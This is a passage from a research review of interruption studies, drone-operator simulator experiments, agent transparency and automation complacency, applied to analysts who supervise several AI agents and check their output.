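Altmann and Trafton (2002) offer the most influential account of this recovery. They argue that a goal is a memory like any other, whereas some psychologists had thought that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a special state, protected from ordinary forgetting. In their account, a goal has a level of activation, which falls when the person stops using it, and it competes with other goals that are still active.

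Suppose the missile analyst is about to check whether a new building has the ventilation a fuel plant would need when an agent asks a question. If the analyst has a few seconds before answering, they can strengthen the goal by rehearsing it ("ventilation next"). The goal decays in memory while they deal with the agent. They then have to retrieve it, which is easier with a cue such as the image still open at the right spot. Resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first useful action on the interrupted task.

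Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested this account with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange pieces to match a target pattern. Unexpected interruptions in the middle of a solution made people slower to resume. The delay was greater when the goal had been suspended for longer and when the interruption was more complex, so time could not be the only cause. In a further experiment, people resumed much more slowly after medium interruptions than after short ones, but long interruptions slowed them hardly any more than medium ones. If forgetting levels off like this in analysts too, a ten-minute question from an agent may be only slightly harder to recover from than a two-minute one.

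People can also forget to resume an interrupted task. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the memory for goals account to remembering to do something later. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an example of forgetting to resume. An air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the resulting trouble for windshear and crashed.

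### Interruptions of a few seconds

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested whether very short interruptions are harmful, using 300 students and a task built on the word UNRAVEL. Each letter of the word stands for a step, and each step is a choice about the letter and digit on the screen. At U, for instance, the participant decides whether a character is underlined or italic, and at R whether one is red or yellow. After L the cycle starts again. The screen does not show which step comes next, so participants have to remember their place.

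Every six steps on average, the task disappeared until the participant typed a short string of characters. The string was four characters long for two hundred students and two for the other hundred. The researchers counted a sequence error when someone carried out the wrong step, and separately counted wrong answers on the right step.

| | Four characters | Two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
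| Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Sequence errors on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions therefore caused about one additional sequence error for every 25 interruptions. People still did each step as accurately as before but were more likely to do the wrong one. The first step was only slightly slower after the longer interruptions (3.04 seconds instead of 2.73), and the researchers found no delay after the shorter ones. A person who had lost their place usually carried on without obvious hesitation.

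Forgetting over time cannot fully explain this, since typing two characters took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attention to the current step normally primes the next one, and that an interruption cuts off this priming. After the longer interruptions, people were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, whereas without an interruption they were more likely to skip. For an analyst working through a list of checks, skipping one is worse than repeating one, because it may let an error through rather than just waste time.

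Most earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, with long delays and no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues think the richer displays in those studies may have let people take time to work out where they had left off. If so, a screen that preserves an analyst's place could lead to noticeable delays instead of unnoticed errors, which would be better for most intelligence work.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

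A breakpoint is a moment between two units of work, when an interruption should be less disruptive because the person has less to keep in mind. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions at breakpoints with interruptions in the middle of a task. The 50 participants did six kinds of task, including adding numbers, reading a passage and filling in a form, each designed to take about 30 seconds. During each interruption, which took about 20 seconds, they chose a headline for a news summary or decided what to do with some shares.

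Half the participants got interruptions about halfway through a task, and the other half got the same interruptions between tasks. Delaying an interruption by perhaps 15 seconds was enough to move it from the middle of a task to the end.

Across six kinds of task, people took 3% to 27% longer when they were interrupted partway through than when they were not interrupted, not counting the interruption itself. The slowdown was largest for counting words and smallest for filling in forms. Reading, the closest of the six to an analyst's work, took 7% longer, or about 3.4 seconds. Interruptions between tasks caused no measurable slowdown.

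The group interrupted mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in ten for the other group. But people in the mid-task group made about as many errors on the tasks without interruptions as on the interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that participants were reserving some attention for the next interruption, though the experiment did not test this. If this explanation is right, an analyst who expects agents to interrupt at any moment may do worse work even during an hour when the agents send nothing.

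Participants also found mid-task interruptions more annoying, rating their annoyance at 11.4 on a 25-point scale, against 7.3 for interruptions between tasks. Anxiety rose in both groups over the session, but nearly twice as much in the group interrupted mid-task (11.7 points against 6.3, on a scale from 20 to 80).

Few real tasks last 30 seconds and end with a click on "finished", so a system needs another way to find breakpoints. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, distinguish three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, a coarse breakpoint might be switching away from the code editor to choose music, a medium one moving from one file to another, and a fine one stopping editing to test the code. In their earlier experiments, people resumed work faster and felt less frustrated when notifications were held until a breakpoint, and coarser breakpoints helped more. However, the researchers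 had marked the breakpoints in advance and sent the notifications by hand.

Oasis automates this by watching what the user does on the computer and holding each notification until it detects a suitable moment. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, tested the statistical models behind this kind of scheduling. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well in new tasks but were worse than expected at telling the sizes of breakpoints apart. Delivering notifications at breakpoints still reduced frustration and reaction time compared with delivering them immediately.

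An analyst's software would detect when the analyst finishes a paragraph or switches documents. It would probably not detect when the analyst, after studying an image for ten minutes, rules out one of three explanations, even though that may be the best time to interrupt.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

Waiting for a breakpoint is only one way to coordinate interruptions. McFarlane compared four, and explained them with the example of a person who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for events that could affect the mission:

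- Immediate: an agent with news interrupts at once, and the person has to deal with it.
- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has something, and the person decides when to look, if at all.
- Mediated: a go-between, such as a digital assistant, decides when the agents may interrupt.
- Scheduled: the agents may interrupt only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

The experiment used a video game in which diplomats jumped from the windows of an embassy and the player moved a pair of stretcher-bearers to bounce each one to safety in three stages. The interruptions were small puzzles in which the player matched shapes or colours. They covered the game while it kept running. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles. The 36 participants practised for about an hour before an hour of measured play.

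In the negotiated version, the screen flashed briefly when a puzzle arrived, and players could move between puzzles and game as they liked. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen and generally held the puzzles back while there were many. The scheduled version delivered whatever had accumulated every 25 seconds. McFarlane's results, where two methods share a cell because the data did not separate them:

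| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Puzzles answered correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles completed | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Promptness on puzzles | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

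McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best choice overall, but that immediate delivery is better when small delays matter a great deal. Negotiation has a serious weakness for warnings, because people who can put off a message sometimes never get to it.

The poor result for scheduled delivery may not carry over to analysts. In McFarlane's experiment, a puzzle arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, so about seven had piled up by each delivery. The player had to clear them all while diplomats fell to the ground out of sight. A half-written report, by contrast, does not change during an interruption. Scheduled delivery could therefore work much better for an analyst drafting a report than for one watching a fast-moving crisis, although the experiment included no task that could be paused.

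Mediation did fairly well, but the mediator's task was easy because it only had to count jumpers. A mediator for analysts would have to estimate how busy an analyst is from much less obvious signs, and somebody would then have to supervise the mediator.

Preferences also varied, with 17 of the 36 participants liking negotiation best and five liking it least. People tended to play the game best with the method they preferred, which is a reason to let analysts choose. It would be better to ask them after they have tried the methods than before, because participants' initial ratings of their own skill and experience did not predict their performance.

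### Faster work under more stress

Interruptions mostly did harm in the experiments above, but *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people finished interrupted work faster. The 48 participants played a personnel manager who had returned from holiday to a full inbox. They answered three sets of 12 emails, one without interruptions and two in which a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged every two minutes with a question. The questions were about personnel in one interrupted set and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

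The emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 minutes with interrupting questions about personnel, and 20.6 minutes with questions on other topics. These times exclude the interruptions themselves. At one interruption every two minutes, there would have been about ten, so the time saved disappears if each lasted more than 15 seconds. An analyst should therefore not expect more alerts to shorten the working day.

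The interrupted replies were slightly shorter, about 29 or 30 words instead of 31, but just as polite and as free of errors. Participants worked faster when interrupted, but their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up the time. They could not tell whether people would adapt to the stress over longer periods or whether it would keep growing.

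Other experiments produced different results. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports that interruptions lengthened task times and had no effect on stress. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity*, researchers at George Mason University found that interruptions lower the quality of people's work. Whether people speed up and whether their work suffers probably depend on the task, so it would be unwise to assume either.

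The 2008 result is still compatible with the harm that other experiments found. An email took under two minutes to answer, and after an interruption participants could still see the question, the fact sheet and their half-written reply. The UNRAVEL task, by contrast, doesn't show participants where they left off. Mark and colleagues also timed whole sets of emails, so, as they note, faster work later could have offset a few slow seconds after each interruption. The errors they counted were slips such as typos and misspelled names, so a reply that overlooked a relevant fact could have been scored as error-free.

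People in Bailey and Konstan's experiment may have compensated in the same way. The group interrupted mid-task was slower on interrupted tasks than on others, yet the two groups did not differ measurably in average time. Perhaps the mid-task group hurried through the other tasks, which would also help explain why they made more errors throughout. But with 25 people in each group, ordinary differences in speed between people could instead have hidden a real slowdown.

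### From short tasks to hypotheses held for days

An analyst may spend two weeks weighing whether a new building is a production line, a repair hall or a decoy, but none of these experiments lasted more than about two and a half hours. It is also uncertain how long people take to recover from an interruption. These experiments measure recovery in seconds, while field studies that Iqbal and Bailey cite put it at 10 to 25 minutes.

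The role of cues seems the part of the memory account most likely to carry over to analysts' work. After a night's sleep, an analyst resumes the question of the building from notes, marked-up images and a draft, whether or not an agent interrupted the day before. These cues preserve conclusions better than doubts. For example, the draft may record that a decoy is unlikely but not that the analyst meant to recheck the only source who had said so.

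Of these experiments, *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* comes closest to testing judgement. It found that an interruption did not change how people gathered information or, overall, how good their choices were. However, the results also suggest that people resumed the task remembering only some of what they had learned before the interruption. The forgotten information will not matter in many choices, but in intelligence analysis it could be the one report that did not fit with the rest.

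Most of the interruptions in these experiments were also unrelated to the main task, whereas an agent's alert might answer the question about the building. The experiments did not compare the value of such information with the disruption it causes. They do give some reason to doubt that relevance makes an alert less disruptive. Questions about personnel caused the email writers as much stress as questions about hot dogs, and an older experiment that McFarlane reviews found weak evidence that an interruption is more disruptive when it resembles the main task. An analyst who reads about a second factory while assessing the first might later confuse the two.

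The experiments apply much better to another part of the job, checking the sources in an agent's report. The analyst opens each source in turn and compares it with the claim, perhaps forty times. This is a sequence of short, similar steps, much like UNRAVEL, and an analyst interrupted at source 23 could easily resume at source 25 without noticing. A tick beside each checked source would probably prevent most of these errors.

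## Simulator experiments with one operator and several unmanned vehicles

Among the settings researchers have long studied, drone simulators come closest to the work of supervising several AI agents. A person in charge of several agents has several tasks running at once, any of which may be the next to need help, whereas someone who checks sources or answers emails has one main task that interruptions break up. In the simulators, one person sets goals for several machines, which carry on alone and run into trouble at different times. The operator has to notice the trouble, decide which machine to help first, and then catch up with the others. The software logs every click, so researchers can measure how long a machine waited for help instead of relying on the operator's memory.

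This research began because drones such as the Predator needed a crew of two, and the US Department of Defense wanted one person to control several. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared the largest number of aircraft that people controlled effectively in nine experiments. People managed one or two when they had little help with navigation or the mission. They managed four or five when the computer proposed actions for them to approve. The number rose to between eight and twelve only when the computer took over navigation or acted unless the person objected.

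The figure of twelve comes from a study of cruise missiles, which fly fast in one direction and leave little time for new instructions. Most of the studies also relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable. The numbers are therefore less reliable than the trend, which is that people can supervise more machines if they give up more decisions. An analyst faces the same trade-off when deciding whether an agent must ask before each new search.

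### Four aircraft in the MAUVE simulator

Cummings and Mitchell tested their wait-time formula in a simulator called MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment). Each operator supervised four identical aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The operator kept the plan up to date by rerouting them around new threats, adding or dropping targets and scheduling checks on whether a strike had worked. Operators could also ask to postpone a strike, and early requests were more likely to be approved. Meanwhile, a simulated superior sent them questions by chat.

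The researchers compared four versions of the planning display:

| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed deadlines, arrival times and the next expected action in a text table |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline for each aircraft |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule |
| Superactive | Used the passive timeline, but armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

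The twelve participants were students, trainee officers and serving military personnel. Nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. Each participant trained for at least an hour and a half and then flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Each participant used one version of the display, so only three people used each version.

The software recorded three reasons for waiting:

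| Why the aircraft waited | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was working on its problem | 82 seconds | 58 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 seconds | 43 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds | 240 seconds |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting on the easier mission and 72% on the harder one. Sometimes aircraft circled a target because the operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area while the operator did nothing. The 36% to 67% fall in predicted capacity mentioned earlier comes from the harder mission. The smallest drop, 36%, was with the superactive version, where operators only had to veto bad strikes and repair the plan but still lost track of aircraft that needed attention.

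These percentages compare two predictions. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the experiment can't show how many would have been too many. With three people per version, one inattentive participant could change a result a lot, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the findings generalise. The software also counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so it would have misclassified someone who was looking at the map and thinking. Even so, the software attributed so much more waiting to unnoticed problems than to queues that unnoticed problems were probably the larger cause.

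In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report that the version of the display made no detectable difference to how well the same people carried out the easier mission. On the harder one, people with the active version did worst, although it gave them more advice than the manual and passive versions. It highlighted possible busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead as prominently as those about to begin, and overloaded operators treated them all as equally likely. They kept trying to postpone strikes to smooth out the later schedule and neglected immediate tasks. A tool that forecasts an analyst's workload could cause the same problem if it doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

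Overloaded operators coped in different ways, which Cummings and Mitchell illustrate with two operators' flight paths. One operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, sent one through a threat area and missed six targets. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that it is better to ignore some vehicles for a while. This would work for an analyst whose agents stop while they wait, but it would be riskier with agents that keep passing their results to others.

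Commanders cancelled some targets by chat message during the missions. Operators still destroyed seven of these targets on the harder mission and one on the easier mission. People with the manual and superactive versions made more of these errors than those with the passive or active versions, even though the superactive group scored highest on questions about what was going on. With only eight errors in all, these differences could be chance. A similar situation arises in intelligence work when a colleague withdraws a source by message while several agents are still using it, and someone has to remember which agents those are.

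### Choosing which vehicle to help

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) separately measures how much a vehicle improves while the operator works with it, how its behaviour changes when the operator leaves it alone, and how well the operator divides attention among the vehicles. It separates these because a low fan-out doesn't show why a person can't supervise more vehicles. Using all three measures gave reasonably good predictions of how results would change with the size of the team, but using only two did not predict this adequately.

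The distinction helps in deciding what to fix when an analyst works with AI agents. If corrections take a long time because an agent's summaries are confusing, making the agent more reliable only partly helps. If the analyst keeps returning to the wrong agent, better summaries may not help much.

Their simulator, RESCU, gave people eight minutes to send vehicles into a maze, collect objects and get the vehicles out again. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles left inside. As in the researchers' 2007 paper, scores peaked at four to six vehicles. The score appeared to fall with eight vehicles, though it would have levelled off if people had left two of them unused. The average participant with eight vehicles sent more than six into the maze in the first minute and then spent much of the last minute trying to get them out.

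People therefore failed to recognise their limit, even in a game with a simple score and several practice missions. Analysts may find their limit harder to recognise, since they can start another agent with a single sentence and may not learn for months that they checked its work badly.

Crandall and Cummings next tried telling people which vehicle to help. They limited the choice to 24 possible orders of priority in each of the eight minutes, which still allows about 110 billion strategies, and used a search algorithm to find a good one. This strategy gave low priority to sending in more vehicles during the last three minutes. The model predicted that people who followed it would lose far fewer vehicles.

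Twelve people then tested the strategy with eight vehicles each. They chose vehicles unaided, chose with the recommended ones highlighted, or let the computer choose. The scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the computer chose. In that condition, people took about 1.6 seconds longer over each interaction, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a vehicle they had not picked. The test was also not entirely fair to the strategy, because a computer upgrade had made one part of the task faster after the researchers calculated it.

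A tool that ranks an analyst's queue would have the same problem on a larger scale. The analyst might need several minutes to understand why one agent's question came first. Showing the reason next to the question would help.

### Several people sharing a fleet

Adding a second person might reduce overload. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs, nine of which were married couples. Participants supervised six robots that searched buildings for bombs and, in the harder version, another eight that looked for buried mines. A simulated commander kept asking them questions, and the researchers measured spare attention by the number of answers.

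In the harder version, people working alone found an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes, and pairs found 30.5. Whetten and colleagues think the second person added so few because people found the easy mines near the entrances first, and the remaining ones were harder to find and less important. But each member of a pair answered 42% more questions than someone working alone and felt 27% less time pressure.

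Pairs also found more mines when one partner controlled most of the mine-hunting robots. The correlation was strong, at 0.89, but only about eight pairs took part in this version, and bombs showed no such relationship. This is weak evidence for giving each analyst a distinct kind of agent to supervise.

The researchers used a computer simulation without human participants to test whether operators' spare attention could improve the robots' work. A simulated robot's performance rose steadily while its operator attended to it and declined afterward. A fully occupied operator returned to each robot only when its performance had fallen to the minimum acceptable level, while an operator with spare time could return earlier and keep performance well above that level. Total performance was highest when operators used only half their capacity. Two operators with five robots each did better than one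 with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication overhead.

The figure of one half depends on the simulation's assumptions, which leave out errors and switch costs, but the reasoning behind it is still a good argument against giving an analyst as many agents as the fan-out formula allows. In the earlier example, an analyst supervising six agents could return to each one just as its searches became unacceptable. With only three agents, the analyst could correct the searches sooner.

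Teams have costs of their own, though. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, ran a series of simulator studies with experienced military drone operators, in groups of five to ten. In one, operators watched a building and reported the vehicles that came and went. The researchers compared three operators sharing three aircraft with one operator who had three aircraft and some extra software tools:

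| | Three operators | One operator with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving the building | 1% | 3% |
| Reported the same vehicle more than once | 25% | 8% |
| Time to settle into the mission | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The team missed less than the single operator but made more duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues conclude that one person does better when the aircraft watch overlapping areas, and a team does better when the areas are unrelated. Duplicate reports could do more harm in intelligence analysis than in this simulator. If two analysts' agents find the same claim and each analyst reports it, a reader may mistake the second report for independent confirmation.

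### An agent that manages the other robots

Another way to reduce the load is to put an agent between the person and the robots. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* describes the US Army Research Laboratory's work on two such arrangements. In one, a person controls all the vehicles through a single agent. In the other, several agents have separate roles, such as planning or managing the vehicles. An analyst might likewise give instructions to one coordinating agent, which directs the search, monitoring and drafting agents.

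The person then deals with fewer machines but depends on the intermediary's account of them. The intermediary also affects the pace of work. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment in which frequent automatic replanning increased operators' workload and eventually worsened the results. A coordinating agent that revised its plan every few minutes could have the same effects on an analyst's work, even if each revision improved the plan.

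Much of the Army's research concerns what such an agent should show about itself, which the researchers call transparency. Their model has three levels. The agent shows its goal and plan at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is at the third.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested these levels with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. In three out of eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the first choice wrong. Participants saw the plan alone, with reasons, or with reasons and a statement of uncertainty (for instance, that fog might affect a vehicle's speed).

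Performance and trust increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, that when the agent was right, participants who saw its reasons accepted its plan 87% of the time. This was an 11% improvement on seeing the plan alone. Also showing the agent's uncertainty raised the figure only to 89%.

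More information can also do harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) had people guide a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested a change of route. In the first experiment, people were less complacent when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When a third version of the agent also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, people became more complacent again and performed worse. The age of a report is relevant, but participants had to decide for themselves what it meant for the route.

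In the second experiment, participants could also see information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. Reasons may be most useful to people who have no other way to check the agent's suggestions. If so, an analyst who has the underlying reports open may gain less from an explanation than one who sees only the agent's summary.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for transparency is. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) write in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance improved "consistently" as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that giving the agent's reasons generally helped, but that adding further information sometimes made performance worse. They disagree partly because high transparency meant showing uncertainty in one experiment,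 predicted outcomes in another and the age of a report in a third.

The results on trust are just as mixed. According to Bhaskara, trust in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty. In the two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose before uncertainty was added and did not increase further afterwards. It is also doubtful whether more trust is a good result in itself. An agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight should not seem more trustworthy just because its display is better. The important outcome is whether people reject its bad plans and accept its good ones. They may check much less carefully when an agent is nearly always right.

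### Watching vehicles and reading text

Porat and colleagues also show how much the number of machines one person can handle depends on the task. In their first study, five operators monitored the technical health of several aircraft, at first with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and finding the cause of a fault took an average of 13 minutes. The researchers then displayed all the aircraft at once and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and operators detected most faults within about five seconds. After the researchers reduced each aircraft to a single icon on the map, one person could monitor 15 to 17 of them.

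The researchers next added graphs to help operators diagnose faults. In 95% of cases, operators now found the cause in under five minutes, but they could handle only about ten aircraft because diagnosis took up more of their attention. In another study, ten operators each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. They had to interpret three unrelated video feeds, although the aircraft were no harder to fly.

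An analyst could probably monitor fifteen agents through icons that show whether each is running, stalled or waiting for approval. Judging their findings is more like interpreting the video feeds. Software can check an engine temperature against a normal range, but it has no such range for judging whether a source's account is plausible.

MAUVE's map showed every aircraft, coloured by what it was doing, yet people still overlooked problems for minutes, which is another reason for caution. An analyst could take much longer to notice an error in an agent's text that nothing flags. Mistakes in the simulators also led to missed targets or lost vehicles by the end of a mission, after eight minutes in RESCU or thirty in MAUVE, while an analyst's mistake may have no visible consequence for a year.

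The transparency results depend on short explanations. In these simulators, the agent's reasoning was shown as a few icons or a line or two about fog, speed or sensors, which the experimenters had designed to be relevant to the decision. An agent built on a language model writes its own explanation, which can run to a page and may leave out what led to its answer. Two extra minutes of reading for each of twenty findings would add 40 minutes to the analyst's work. The finding that transparency adds no workload therefore probably doesn't apply to such agents, although the advantage of seeing reasons might.

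Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point to a closer parallel in military operations centres, where staff who follow several chat conversations at once often do worse at their main task. The researchers suggest that the variety of tasks may limit people more than the number of tasks. An analyst might find it easier to supervise six agents that all search shipping records than three that work on missiles, sanctions and an election.

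## Experiments on detecting rare errors in reliable automation

Operators in the MAUVE simulator had a new problem every few minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. An analyst with good agents may go a whole day without encountering a mistake. As agents improve, they make fewer errors, but people tend to find a smaller share of those that remain. The evidence comes from experiments in which people monitored automation in a simulated cockpit or searched images for objects that rarely appeared, such as a knife in a suitcase.

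### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

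For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant share were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with the changing share.

The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that good automation makes people careless. Some of the people with a constant routine had a poor one, and they may have stopped checking because it always behaved the same way. This distinction may not help the analyst much, because an agent that is right 99% of the time, month after month, is both good and constant.

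When Parasuraman and colleagues had people do the monitoring task alone, without the tracking and fuel-management tasks, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Consistent with this, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes complacency to people with several tasks shifting their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

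The review links complacency to automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake when a decision aid is imperfect. People overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out (an omission error), or they follow its bad advice (a commission error). Neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals, so reminding analysts to stay alert is unlikely to help much. Agencies adopt agents to give analysts time for other work. Analysts who must check the agents during that work are in much the same position as the participants with the tracking task.

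Making someone a full-time checker also creates a problem with vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long period. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. The cockpit sessions lasted only half an hour each, so the good results for people with no other task may not hold for a whole shift.

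Boredom and complacency may also be separate problems. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable, and found no such effect. The experiment had only 16 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Why people miss rare targets

The cockpit experiment did not vary how often malfunctions occurred, but *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) varied how often targets appeared in a simulated baggage check. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

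The effect is stronger for even rarer items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the journal article on these results, reports that an item's frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in how often players found it.

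This matters for agents because an overall error rate combines many kinds of error. If 1% of an agent's outputs are wrong, most of those may contain a wrong date or a dead link, and perhaps one in two thousand may confuse two companies with similar names. An analyst could become good at spotting wrong dates and still miss a confusion between companies.

Professionals miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Half the mammograms showed cancer. The researchers spread them over nine months so that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

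The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and the other eight by at least one, so all 15 were visible. The settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues plausibly argue that this should have made the readers less careful, but a three-hour session with nothing else to do may also have helped them concentrate.

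The effect has two standard explanations, and both may apply at once. One is that people adopt a stricter criterion when they expect to find nothing, so they demand more evidence before they report a doubtful shape. The other is that people who rarely find anything give up early, spending less time on each image before they answer "nothing here". Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found signs of both in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. When 98% of the images contained a target, the pattern reversed. People missed very few targets, raised many more false alarms, and took far longer to say that an image was clear.

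Suppose an agent reports that a trading company owns a certain ship, but the source names a different company with almost the same name. An analyst with a strict criterion for reporting an error opens the source and notices the difference, but attributes it to spelling. An analyst who stops checking early never opens the source. A button that forces analysts to open the source would make the second analyst look at it, but would not help the first, who had already done so.

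The evidence for the stricter criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Moving from medium to low prevalence shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), which is very large for psychology. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from harmless items, did not change reliably. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data to be included. The true shift could therefore be smaller, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

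If sensitivity does not change, people can miss fewer errors only by raising more false alarms, as with an agent that has an adjustable alert threshold. This trade-off is often worthwhile for an analyst who can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes by consulting a source.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Analysts seldom learn so quickly whether they were right, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. An analyst who shifted this way would flag harmless wording as an error. But radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers, even though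 they do not find out at once whether a scan they passed was clear.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges the standard account. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the low-prevalence effect.

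People whose minds wandered took longer to say that a display was empty, whereas people who give up early are faster, so the two explanations differ. However, the researchers could only ask people whether their minds had wandered, and tiredness might have caused both the wandering and the misses. If Dewis and colleagues are right, shorter checking sessions could help more than any change to the criterion.

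### Aids that raise false alarms and aids that miss errors

An agency might give the analyst a second automated aid that flags suspicious outputs. The aid can fail by flagging sound work or by missing an error, and people react differently to these two failures. Dixon and Wickens, who studied this with simulated drones, distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is getting on with other work when there is no alert.

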